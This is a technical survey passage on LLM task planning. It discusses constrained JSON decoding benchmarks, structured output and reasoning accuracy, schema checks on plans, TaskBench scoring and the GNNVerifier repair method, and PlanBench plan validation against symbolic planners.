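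Google also offers structured outputs for Gemini, but warns that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that this warning is too vague to help in designing a schema, and says that OpenAI's and Grok's models accepted the same schema. OpenAI and Anthropic also support only part of the JSON Schema language.

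### How many schemas work, and how fast

In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much those restrictions matter. They collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six constrained-decoding systems. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of schemas the system accepted, and the second is the share for which it also produced matching output.

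| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function definitions | 100% / 90% | 98% / 96% | 99% / 95% | 89% / 89% |
| GitHub, medium | 100% / 38% | 79% / 69% | 72% / 29% | 13% / 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 100% / 13% | 60% / 41% | 47% / 3% | 9% / 9% |

Guidance and Outlines are open-source programs. Their results and those in the "model alone" column come from a very small Llama model, so the OpenAI column isn't directly comparable. Even so, OpenAI's near-perfect reliability clearly came partly from rejecting difficult schemas. The figures are from early 2025, and OpenAI may accept more schemas now. The plan schema above is closer to a function definition than to the GitHub schemas, so it should cause little trouble.

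Some systems accept a schema but fail to enforce part of it. The open-source XGrammar allowed invalid output at least once in 38 of the 45 categories in the official JSON Schema test suite, while Guidance did so in one. Checking the finished plan against the schema again is therefore worthwhile, and it takes very little compute.

Constrained decoding can save time. On function definitions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 6.4 with Guidance and about 30 with Outlines, which also needed 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. Guidance is faster because it inserts text without running the model where the grammar allows only one continuation. A plan has many such places, since every step repeats the same five field names.

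In later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, nine open models answered school maths problems in JSON. The share of replies that parsed ranged from 0.2% to 98.6% across models without constraints, and from 88.4% to 100% with them. Many of the failures were trivial, such as correct JSON wrapped in code-block markers, which a line of code could remove.

### Does writing JSON weaken reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that it does. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, varying the wording of the prompts, and compared answers in free text with answers in JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the reasoning tasks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and Last Letter asks for the last letters of four names, joined together.

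| Model and task | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

These drops are huge, but much of the damage seems to come from how the experiment used JSON. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 put the `answer` field before the `reason` field. Models write from left to right, so GPT-3.5 was answering before it reasoned. Tam and colleagues say that parsing errors were not the main cause, which doesn't fit one of their largest drops. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when asked for JSON, and 60% of its JSON replies there failed to parse.

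Classification often improved. Gemini's accuracy at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases rose from 41.6% to 84.9% in JSON mode. When Tam and colleagues tested Structured Outputs itself, with GPT-4o mini, accuracy was slightly lower than with free text on GSM8K (91.7% against 94.6%) and slightly higher on Last Letter (86.1% against 83.1%).

The published rebuttal came from .txt, which has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that the free-text and JSON prompts were different. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, giving a schema or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking swapped objects. The Last Letter test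 has 150 questions, so that gain is about six questions. These results are decent evidence that structured output doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, but weak evidence that it improves it.

Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and their results seem to disagree. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on hard maths, science and logic questions in four formats, including JSON. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. They conclude that most of the loss comes from asking for the format. This is true on average, but for three of the six models, enforcing JSON nearly doubled the loss on competition maths. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost 9.1 points without enforcement and 15.6 with it.

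Nguyen and colleagues found instead that, with the same prompt and format, accuracy was as good or better with the schema enforced in nearly every comparison. They also prove that if the correct answer is legal under the schema, masking cannot lower its probability, because it divides the model's original probability for that answer by a product of $Z_t$ values, none of which exceeds 1. The proof assumes the model's reasoning is fixed, so it does not apply when the model has to reason inside the JSON, where the constraint can change the reasoning too.

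Most of the disagreement is probably about scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from replies that didn't parse, so their figures mainly measure reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues counted those replies as wrong. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K in unconstrained JSON and 86.7% with constraints, a difference clearly due to formatting rather than arithmetic ability. The stricter scoring is more relevant to executing plans, because an executor can't run a plan it can't parse.

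Both groups recommend letting the model reason freely before it writes JSON. One method is to let the model answer in free text and convert the answer with a second call. For Lee and colleagues' open models, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before replying raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a one-pass method that leaves the constraints off until the model produces a trigger token. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this method on Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0%, compared with 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field. Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with the trigger token (76.4%) than with the JSON field (79.6%).

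The benefit depends heavily on how capable the model is. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), structured output is safe on tasks a model already gets right more than 90% of the time and neutral for strong models on hard tasks, but weaker models should reason first and format afterwards. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises a similar concern about models with under 3 billion parameters, for which handling the schema can be a substantial part of the work. In Lee and colleagues' tests, three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing by answering in JSON.

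None of these experiments involved plans. The answers were mostly a number, a letter or a short string, whereas a planner has to work out a set of dependencies. It makes sense to have a small open model discuss the steps in ordinary text before writing the JSON. The format probably makes little difference for a current frontier model that already reasons before replying.

### What the schema lets through

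The next table shows the results of checking faulty versions of the five-step plan against the schema above. The last column uses a stricter schema in which every step id and dependency must be one of t1 to t5.

| Fault | Schema above | Ids fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| t3 has no `minutes` field | Blocked | Blocked |
| t3 lasts "thirty" minutes | Blocked | Blocked |
| t5 depends on t6, which doesn't exist | Allowed | Blocked |
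| t1 depends on t5, making a loop | Allowed | Allowed |
| t3 lasts 300 minutes instead of 30 | Allowed | Allowed |
| t3 has an empty dependency list | Allowed | Allowed |

A schema can set a maximum duration if the provider supports that feature, but the limit would have to allow for the longest plausible step, so a 300-minute analysis would probably pass. A dependency loop also passes, because each dependency is valid on its own and a program can detect the loop only by following the dependencies from step to step. Validators such as those in *SPIN* and *DynAMO* run this check after the planner has finished.

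A schema can restrict step ids with an `enum`, a list of permitted values, but the developer must write the list before the plan exists. If the list runs from t1 to t20 to allow for longer plans, a five-step plan can still refer to a missing t6. A developer who knows that the plan will have exactly five steps can give each step its own list, so that t3 may depend only on t1 and t2. This also prevents loops, but developers rarely know the number of steps in advance. An `enum` suits tool names much better, because the developer knows beforehand which tools the system has. For example, one could list HuggingGPT's 24 task types.

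Restricting the values can also correct mistakes. When Nguyen and colleagues required Last Letter answers to have exactly four letters, accuracy rose by up to 17.4 points. In one case, the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then answered "oya". With the constraint, it answered "oyaa".

Blocking one mistake may lead the model to make another. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write 89,000 where the schema forbids commas, and ends up with 890000. The same could happen with step ids. If the planner is about to write t6, which doesn't exist, and the grammar blocks it, it might write t2 instead. A validator would have caught the reference to t6, but t2 is a real step, so the wrong dependency passes every structural check.

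## TaskBench: how often models get dependencies right, and a trained checker that repairs them

A dependency on the wrong step can pass every structural check, so measuring how often models make this mistake requires a correct plan for comparison. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), from the group behind HuggingGPT, provides a reference plan for each of 17,331 requests. A program compares the tools and dependencies in a model's plan with those in the reference, without running either plan. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence that a plan can be executed or would achieve its goal.

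*GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference plans to train a small neural network that finds likely faults in a plan. A language model then tries to fix those faults.

### Writing requests to fit plans

In the HuggingGPT experiments, experts wrote reference plans for only 46 complex requests. TaskBench is much larger because Shen and colleagues worked backwards, starting with a plan and having GPT-4 write a request that the plan would satisfy. They call this back-instruct, and it has four steps:

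1. They build a tool graph, in which an arrow runs from one tool to another if the first produces a type of data that the second accepts. Speech recognition produces text, for example, so it has an arrow to translation.
2. A program samples a small part of this graph, which can be a single tool, a chain or a branching graph, with up to ten tools.
3. GPT-4 receives the sampled tools and arrows. It writes a request, a description of each step and the inputs for each tool.
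4. Two automatic filters and then human reviewers remove samples in which the request and the plan don't fit together. About 61% of the 28,271 generated samples survived.

TaskBench has three sets of tools. The first has 23 types of Hugging Face model and 225 arrows, and the second has 40 multimedia tools, such as a video editor, and 449 arrows. The third has 40 daily-life services, such as web search and shopping, and 1,560 arrows (40 × 39), so every service has an arrow to every other. These arrows show only that one service may come after another, not that data can pass between them. Shen and colleagues wrote documentation for these services but no working code.

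The arrows make the requests more complex. Three experts rated the complexity of samples from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.01 with back-instruct, 3.27 when GPT-4 received the tools without the arrows, and 2.01 when it chose the tools itself.

Some errors got through the filters. When Shen and colleagues checked 148 samples by hand, they found faults in 18, or about 12% (the 95% interval is roughly 8–18%). In one faulty sample, the user wants a livelier version of an invitation and some videos that match its sentiment. The reference plan sends the output of the sentiment analysis to the rewriting tool, so the tool would rewrite a label such as "positive" instead of the invitation. A model that planned this request correctly would lose marks. Some faults don't affect the scores for tools and dependencies, because they concern only the inputs or the wording of the request.

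The models under test write their plans as JSON. A plan that translates a German greeting and reads it aloud would look like this, leaving out the step descriptions:

```json
{"task_nodes": [
   {"task": "Translation", "arguments": ["Guten Morgen"]},
   {"task": "Text-to-Speech", "arguments": ["<node-0>"]}],
 "task_links": [
   {"source": "Translation", "target": "Text-to-Speech"}]}
```

As in HuggingGPT, the dependency appears twice, once as a placeholder and once as a link. The links identify tools by name, not step number, so they would be ambiguous if a plan used the same tool twice. The instructions to GPT-4 allow each tool only once per plan, which avoids this problem but means TaskBench doesn't test requests such as translating two documents and comparing them.

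### Node F1, edge F1 and exact match

F1 is a standard way to compare two sets. Precision is the share of the predicted items that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference items that the model predicted, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{p + r},$$

where $m$ is the number of matching items, $p$ the number predicted and $r$ the number in the reference. Node F1 applies this formula to the tools and edge F1 applies it to the dependencies. A predicted dependency counts as a match only if the tools at both ends are right. Exact-match accuracy is the share of plans in which all the tools and all the dependencies agree with the reference.

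The reference in this example is the data-and-images plan, which has five steps and four dependencies: t1→t3, t2→t4, t3→t5 and t4→t5. If a model omits the captioning step and links the image download straight to the report, its plan has four steps, all in the reference, so node F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.89. The plan has three dependencies, t1→t3, t3→t5 and t2→t5. The first two match the reference, so edge F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. Exact match is 0. The table adds two other faulty plans.

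| Plan | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits t4 and links t2 to t5 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Has all five steps but omits t1→t3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Has everything, plus t1→t5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

The extra dependency in the last row doesn't affect the job, because the report already waits for the analysis, which waits for the data. In the second row, the analysis could start before the data arrives because a dependency is missing. Yet the two plans' edge F1 scores differ by only 0.03, and both fail exact match. All three scores measure how closely a plan matches the reference, not how much damage a difference would do.

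The first row also shows why edge F1 is usually lower than node F1. Leaving out one of the five steps removed two of the four correct dependencies. If a model chose each tool correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would get both ends of a dependency right only 64% of the time, even if it made no mistakes about the dependencies themselves.

### How models score

On the Hugging Face tools, the hardest of the three sets, GPT-4 scored 81.54 on node F1 and 54.70 on edge F1 in the original tests. (Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.) Llama-2-13b-chat, a small open model from the same period, scored 48.47 and 7.30, so it found roughly half the tools and almost none of the dependencies.

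Hao and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-235B, on 500 requests from each set. Each table cell gives node F1, edge F1 and, where available, exact match.

| Model | Hugging Face | Multimedia | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original tests | 69.5 / 33.4 | 72.8 / 44.0 | 85.4 / 60.7 |
| GPT-4, original tests | 81.5 / 54.7 | 90.9 / 69.3 | 96.9 / 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, 2026 | 79.6 / 55.3 / 34.2% | 85.9 / 64.4 / 49.6% | 97.1 / 84.2 / 72.8% |
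| Qwen3-235B, 2026 | 82.4 / 58.6 / 34.2% | 89.4 / 71.6 / 53.4% | 97.6 / 67.0 / 54.2% |

Shen and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two F1 scores that relationships between tools are harder for models to predict than the tools themselves. Much of the gap probably arises because a predicted dependency can be correct only if both of the tools it connects are correct. Li and Zhang (2026) separated the two causes in *DiG-Plan*, using small open models. When they gave the correct tools to the model that predicts dependencies, its recall rose from 0.398 to 0.675. Wrong tools therefore explain a large part of the missing dependencies, but the model still missed about a third of all dependencies when it had the correct tools.

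Li and Zhang also counted the types of error in plans for 334 requests that needed several tools. Dependencies were missing from 82.9% of the plans, tools were missing from 76.9%, and only 6.9% contained a loop. A structural validator would catch the loops but few of the other errors.

Exact match falls quickly as plans get longer. On a set of 6,281 requests, GPT-4 matched the reference for 96.16% of those that needed one tool, 60.39% of those that needed three, 41.58% for five and 25.00% for eight. Its overall accuracy of 67.25% overstates how well it handles dependencies, because a third of the requests needed only one tool and so had none. Without those requests, accuracy was about 53%.

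GPT-4o did no better on the Hugging Face tools than GPT-4 had, but the two models were not tested on the same requests, and errors in the reference plans limit every model's score. Work on TaskBench has also kept to fairly old or small models. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (October 2026) still uses Qwen3-235B as one of its planners. *GRAFT* (2026) uses two of the three tool sets to test another method for training planners.

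*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models are much better at this. It tested 12 models on 1,109 requests that required a complete plan and list of tool calls. A language model judged whether each plan was logical, could be executed and met the whole request.

| Model | Correct plans | Plans with a logic error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 6.9% |
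| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 36.4% |

A logic error here means an invalid dependency, a wrong order, a missing prerequisite or circular reasoning, so this category is the closest to what edge F1 measures. GPT-5 made such errors about one-sixth as often as GPT-4o, but it still failed to produce a correct plan for a quarter of the requests, most often because it broke an explicit instruction. On a subset of requests, its share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% when the tool list also included irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones.

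These percentages can't be converted into TaskBench scores, but they affect how to read the repair experiments below. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B left many mistakes for a checker to repair, and a better planner would probably leave fewer.

### A checker trained on damaged plans

A validator can check that a tool accepts the type of data it receives, but this doesn't show whether the plan needs another step in between. In the plan that omits captioning, the image download might well connect to a report writer that accepts images. Hao and colleagues trained their checker, GNNVerifier, to detect that a plan like this is unusual.

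The checker is a graph neural network, a type of network that takes a graph as input. The software first converts the plan into a graph and attaches information to each step and dependency. For a step, this includes:

- numerical representations of the meaning of the step's description and the tool's documentation
- the types of data the tool accepts and produces
- how well the tool fits the description, compared with the ten most similar tools

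For a dependency, it includes:

- whether the output type of the first tool fits the input type of the second
- how often the first tool leads directly to the second in the training plans
- how often the training plans have one or two other tools between them

The last item can help identify missing steps. If images in the training plans are usually captioned between download and report, a direct link from t2 to t5 suggests that a captioning step is missing.

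The network then updates its representation of each step using the steps connected to it. It does this three times, so information can travel up to three links. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the whole plan, a risk for each step (the estimated probability that the tool is wrong) and a risk for each link (the estimated probability that something is missing there).

Training a network to find errors requires plans with known errors, and TaskBench has only the reference plans. Hao and colleagues therefore added faults themselves, so they knew where each one was. They made two to four faulty copies of each reference plan, most with one fault and some with two or three. For half the faults, they replaced a tool with another, usually a similar one. For the rest, they removed steps, either by deleting one or more in a row and joining the steps on either side, or by merging two to four steps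 into one.

The researchers kept only damaged plans whose data types still fitted together. A type-checking rule would pass all of them, so the network had to learn from the request, the step descriptions and the patterns in the training plans.

The target for a plan's overall score is

$$y = e^{-c/\tau},$$

where $c$ is the total cost of the damage and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how quickly the target falls. An undamaged plan has $c = 0$ and a target of 1. Deleting steps costs more if there are several of them or if they are closely related to the request. The network learns to score whole plans first and to locate faults second.

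If a new plan scores below a threshold, a language model can repair it with at most three edits. The model receives the riskiest places in the plan, with up to three candidate tools for each, and can replace a tool, insert one on a link, or do nothing. For the plan without captioning, the right edit would be to insert the captioning tool between t2 and t5. The network then scores the edited plan, and the software keeps it only if the score has gone up.

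The language model can't use these edits to delete an unnecessary step or simply move a link from one step to another. Yet Hao and colleagues motivate the method with a plan that sends a poster and a chart to each other's tools, a swap that a type check would miss because the file types match. The language model would have to undo this swap indirectly, by replacing tools. The damaged training plans also don't include any swapped links.

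### What repair achieved

Hao and colleagues compared GNNVerifier with three alternatives, each of which could revise a plan once. In self-revision, the language model improves its own plan without being told what is wrong. VeriCoder has a language model check the steps against the request and suggest changes. Hao and colleagues adapted VeriPlan, a rule-based checker, to test each link against the tool graph and return invalid links to the language model. The next table shows exact match when GPT-4o wrote the whole plan in one go. UltraTool is a separate benchmark with a larger tool graph.

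| Method | Hugging Face | Multimedia | Daily life | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| Self-revision | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| VeriCoder | 34.0% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 26.5% |
| VeriPlan (rules) | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

Each set has 500 test requests, so GNNVerifier's gains amount to 48 more matching plans on the Hugging Face tools, 45 on multimedia and about 30 on daily life. The first two gains are too large to be chance. But most of the Hugging Face plans still didn't match after repair. Results with Qwen3-235B were similar. Exact match rose from 34.2% to 45.8% on the Hugging Face tools and from 53.4% to 63.2% on multimedia.

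The gain on the daily-life tools is harder to interpret. For plans that GPT-4o built one step at a time, the checker raised exact match from 45.2% to 76.4% and edge F1 from 57.01 to 85.83, while node F1 stayed at 96.59. Replacing or inserting a tool would normally change node F1 too, and it is unclear from the description of the edits how the links improved so much without that change. On the Hugging Face and multimedia tools, both F1 scores rose, as one would expect if the checker were finding wrong and missing tools.

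The rule-based checker can only fix links that the tool graph rules out. It changed nothing on daily life, where every service may follow every other and so no link can be invalid. It also changed nothing in any TaskBench set when an earlier system, GNN4Plan, wrote the plans. GNN4Plan uses a graph neural network to pick a plan from the tool graph (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents*), so its links are valid from the start. On UltraTool, the rules did almost as well as the trained checker (42.4% against 42.8%) and had slightly higher node and edge F1. They need no training data, so it makes sense to try them first wherever tools have restrictive input and output types.

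Another option is to write several plans and choose one. Li and Zhang trained a small scoring program to do this and tested it on five candidate plans per request. It raised node F1 from 0.685 to 0.716 and the recall of dependencies from 0.244 to 0.309, compared with taking the first candidate. Always choosing the candidate with the best tools, which requires seeing the reference, would have given a node F1 of 0.768. Selection can't fix a mistake that all the candidates share, whereas GNNVerifier can add a tool missing from the planner's output.

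### Why self-revision did so badly

Self-revision reduced exact match on all four sets, including a drop from 72.8% to 48.2% on daily life. GPT-4o still chose nearly all the right tools there, with node F1 going from 97.12 to 96.93, but it got more of the links between them wrong, and edge F1 fell from 84.21 to 60.12.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. A link between daily-life services means only that one comes after the other, and the sampling program chose the links before any request existed. If a user wants to book a restaurant and buy a gift, the reference may have the gift wait for the booking, even though either could come first. If a model reviewed this plan and removed the link, the plan would no longer match the reference and would be counted as a failure.

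Two results in the original tests also suggest that the daily-life links partly follow a convention. GPT-4's edge F1 was 83.47 on chains but only 42.01 on branching plans, although its node F1 was above 96 on both. With one worked example, the older text-davinci-003 had a much higher edge F1 than GPT-4 (72.00 against 50.56), even though GPT-4 chose the tools slightly better. The older model probably scored higher because it wrote its links more like the reference, not because it understood the order of everyday errands better.

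Sun and colleagues found that self-revision can help when the judge accepts different plans. They had six open models revise complete plans. When the models had no guidance about what to look for, the share of correct plans changed by −4.7 to +6.7 points. When they had a list of six error types to check for, such as missing subtasks and broken constraints, the share rose by 12.7 to 29.3 points. Criticism from a separate critic using the same list raised it more, by 25.3 to 38.0 points.

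The self-revision that Hao and colleagues tested had no such list, so its small losses on the Hugging Face and multimedia tools are consistent with these results. The collapse on daily life is not, and the way TaskBench scores links is a likely reason. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 48.2% alone that GPT-4o made a quarter of its plans worse. (How well models criticise their own plans on formal problems, where a program can check every action, is a separate question.)

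### Does a match with the reference mean a better plan?

Exact match rejects sound plans that differ from the reference. They can differ in the daily-life links or in the choice of tools. For example, an image-captioning model and a model that answers questions about images can both describe a photo, but the reference contains only one of them. Li and Zhang list this among the difficulties of the task, since several plans may be valid and the benchmark has only one reference per request. GPT-4o's 34.2% on the Hugging Face tools therefore probably underestimates how often it chose the right tools and links. The size of the underestimate is unknown because none of these experiments measured how many rejected plans were sound.

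The scores can also overstate how good a plan is. Exact match covers only tools and links, so a plan can match and still give a tool the wrong file or setting. TaskBench scores inputs with a separate F1, which counts an input as correct only if the tool, the parameter's name and its value are all right. GPT-4 scored 60.86 on the Hugging Face tools and 72.31 on the multimedia tools. Some plans that matched the reference exactly would therefore have failed when run.

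TaskBench is more reliable for ranking models. Shen and colleagues found that its ranking agreed strongly with one by human evaluators, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89 (1 means identical rankings). A benchmark that rejects sound alternative plans can still rank models correctly if it rejects them at a similar rate for every model. But this reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons of repair methods, because self-revision can move a plan away from the reference for good reasons, whereas GNNVerifier learned from reference plans and moves new plans towards what they usually contain.

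The more serious problem with the results is that the checker was tested on plans made the same way as its training plans. For each set of tools, Hao and colleagues trained and tuned it on 3,000 of the benchmark's plans and tested it on 500 others, all produced with the same tool graph, sampling program and GPT-4 prompt. A checker could do well by learning which tools TaskBench tends to combine, whether or not those combinations suit the request.

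One of their own experiments partly supports this worry. Without the counts of how often tools follow one another in the training plans, the improvement in exact match shrank from 9.6 points to 3.0 on the Hugging Face tools, and from 9.0 to 2.2 on multimedia. In TaskBench, these counts partly reflect how a program sampled a graph. But removing the step descriptions and the measure of how well each tool fits its step reduced the gains even more, to 1.4 and 0.4 points, so the checker also depends on what the steps are supposed to do.

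GNN4Plan's results also suggest that a checker has much less to fix when the planner already keeps to the tool graph. With GPT-4o and before any repair, GNN4Plan reached an exact match of 41.2% on the Hugging Face tools, 57.0% on multimedia and 78.8% on daily life, close to what GNNVerifier achieved by repairing GPT-4o's direct plans. Adding GNNVerifier to GNN4Plan raised exact match by only 2.6, 3.6 and 0.2 points.

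A company may want a checker that learns local habits. If the company has thousands of plans that worked, a checker that spots departures from them is useful, and the counts would then reflect real jobs. The results don't show whether such a checker would work with new tools, because Hao and colleagues trained and tested it within each set of tools. Training it on the Hugging Face tools and testing it on the multimedia tools would have been more informative.

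Running the repaired plans would be a better test of both objections. Hao and colleagues didn't do this, but Sun and colleagues ran plans repaired by their own method on two benchmarks that simulate working tools. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan under instructions not to leak the answer, and the original planner revised it. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the share of GPT-4o's plans that the judge rated correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average reward for carrying out the tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone ran the repaired plans for the Hugging Face tools, the improvement might likewise be smaller than the 9.6-point gain in their scores.

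## PlanBench: testing plans by simulating their actions

TaskBench can mark down a sound plan for differing from the reference. A program can check a plan without a reference if it is given a description of what each action requires and changes. It simulates the actions in order from the initial situation, and accepts any plan that meets every action's requirements and ends at the goal.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to test language models on small formal puzzles. GPT-4 solved about a third of the main set. Language models have since caught up with specialised planning programs on much harder problems, but researchers still disagree about whether a model's plans need an outside check.

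### Checking a plan action by action

The simulator represents the state of the world as a set of facts. Let $\text{pre}(a)$ be the preconditions of action $a$, and let $\text{add}(a)$ and $\text{del}(a)$ be the facts it makes true and false. The action is possible in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

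After the last action, the simulator checks that every goal fact is in the final state.

PlanBench's main puzzle is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks around on a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds x |
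| Put down x | Hand holds x | x is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds x, y is clear |
| Stack x on y | Hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, y is no longer clear, hand is empty |

Suppose the red block is on the blue one, the blue and yellow blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have blue on yellow. A model proposes three steps:

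1. Unstack red from blue.
2. Pick up blue.
3. Stack blue on yellow.

Step 1 is possible. Afterwards, the hand holds red, and blue is clear. Step 2 requires blue to be on the table and clear, which it is, and the hand to be empty, which it isn't. The simulator stops there and reports the failed precondition. Putting red down on the table before step 2 fixes the plan. Stacking red on yellow would also empty the hand, but then step 3 would fail because yellow would no longer be clear.

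The faulty plan would have passed every structural check if the model had written it as JSON, with each step depending on the one before.

Most studies of this kind use VAL, a validator that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004. It takes the PDDL description of the actions, the problem and the plan, and performs the checks above. VAL accepts any plan that works, even if it is longer than necessary. In one of PlanBench's published examples, GPT-4 used six actions instead of the reference plan's four because it moved a block unnecessarily. PlanBench counts that plan as a success, although TaskBench's exact match would have rejected it.

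### Disguised puzzles

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 about delivering packages by truck and plane. Software generates each problem in PDDL, translates it into English with templates, and translates the model's answer back so a validator can check it. Besides writing plans, the models do related tasks, such as judging someone else's plan or replanning after something unexpected happens.

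GPT-4 wrote a correct plan for 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems (34.3%). It did slightly worse, at 31.8%, when it only had to predict the state after a given series of actions, as the simulator does. It judged plans correctly 58.6% of the time. To judge an invalid plan correctly, it had to identify either the first impossible action and a missing precondition, or an unmet goal.

A model might solve block puzzles by remembering similar ones or relying on what words like "stack" mean. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore replaced the names of actions and facts with misleading words in one version (Mystery Blocksworld) and random strings in another. The rules and solutions stay the same, as in Debnath and colleagues' later experiment, but PlanBench replaces all the names at once. With the misleading words, GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3%.

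In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the misleading words back, but it still solved only 10% of the problems. Since models are good at translation, this suggests that GPT-4 mostly wasn't working from the rules.

The same paper tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about a week after its release in September 2024. Reasoning models write a long train of thought before they answer. Fast Downward is a widely used symbolic planner.

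| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks | not tested | 23.6% | not tested |

This was a large improvement, but it was expensive and didn't extend to longer problems. o1-preview took 40 to 111 seconds per problem on average and cost about $42 per hundred problems, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

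o1-preview was also bad at noticing that a problem had no solution. Of 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 and wrote a full plan for 54. (For the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation.) An executor that trusted those 54 plans would have started jobs that could not succeed.

### Language models against symbolic planners

In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%, compared with 97.85% for Fast Downward. Success rates varied widely between types of problem.

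| Problem type | Fast Downward | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator: carry passengers between floors | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite: point and calibrate instruments | 100% | 85.0% |
| Barman: mix drinks with limited glasses and hands | 100% | 28.6% |
| Tidybot: put away objects that block each other | 89.5% | 5.3% |

Goebel and Zips asked for the plans in JSON, with a reason for choosing each action and a statement confirming that it was correct. These confirmations evidently didn't make the plans executable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking's plans for the barman domain averaged 100 actions, of which only about the first 21 could run before one broke a rule.

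Across all the problems, 73.4% of the actions o1 planned could run, compared with 13.9% for Llama 405B. The o1 figure somewhat overstates the model's performance because o1 sometimes declared a solvable problem impossible and wrote no plan, which left no actions to count as failures.

Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) compared language models with symbolic planners on 360 new problems of eight types. The hardest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of more than a thousand steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the result. Each symbolic planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

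| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (symbolic) | 227 | 227 |
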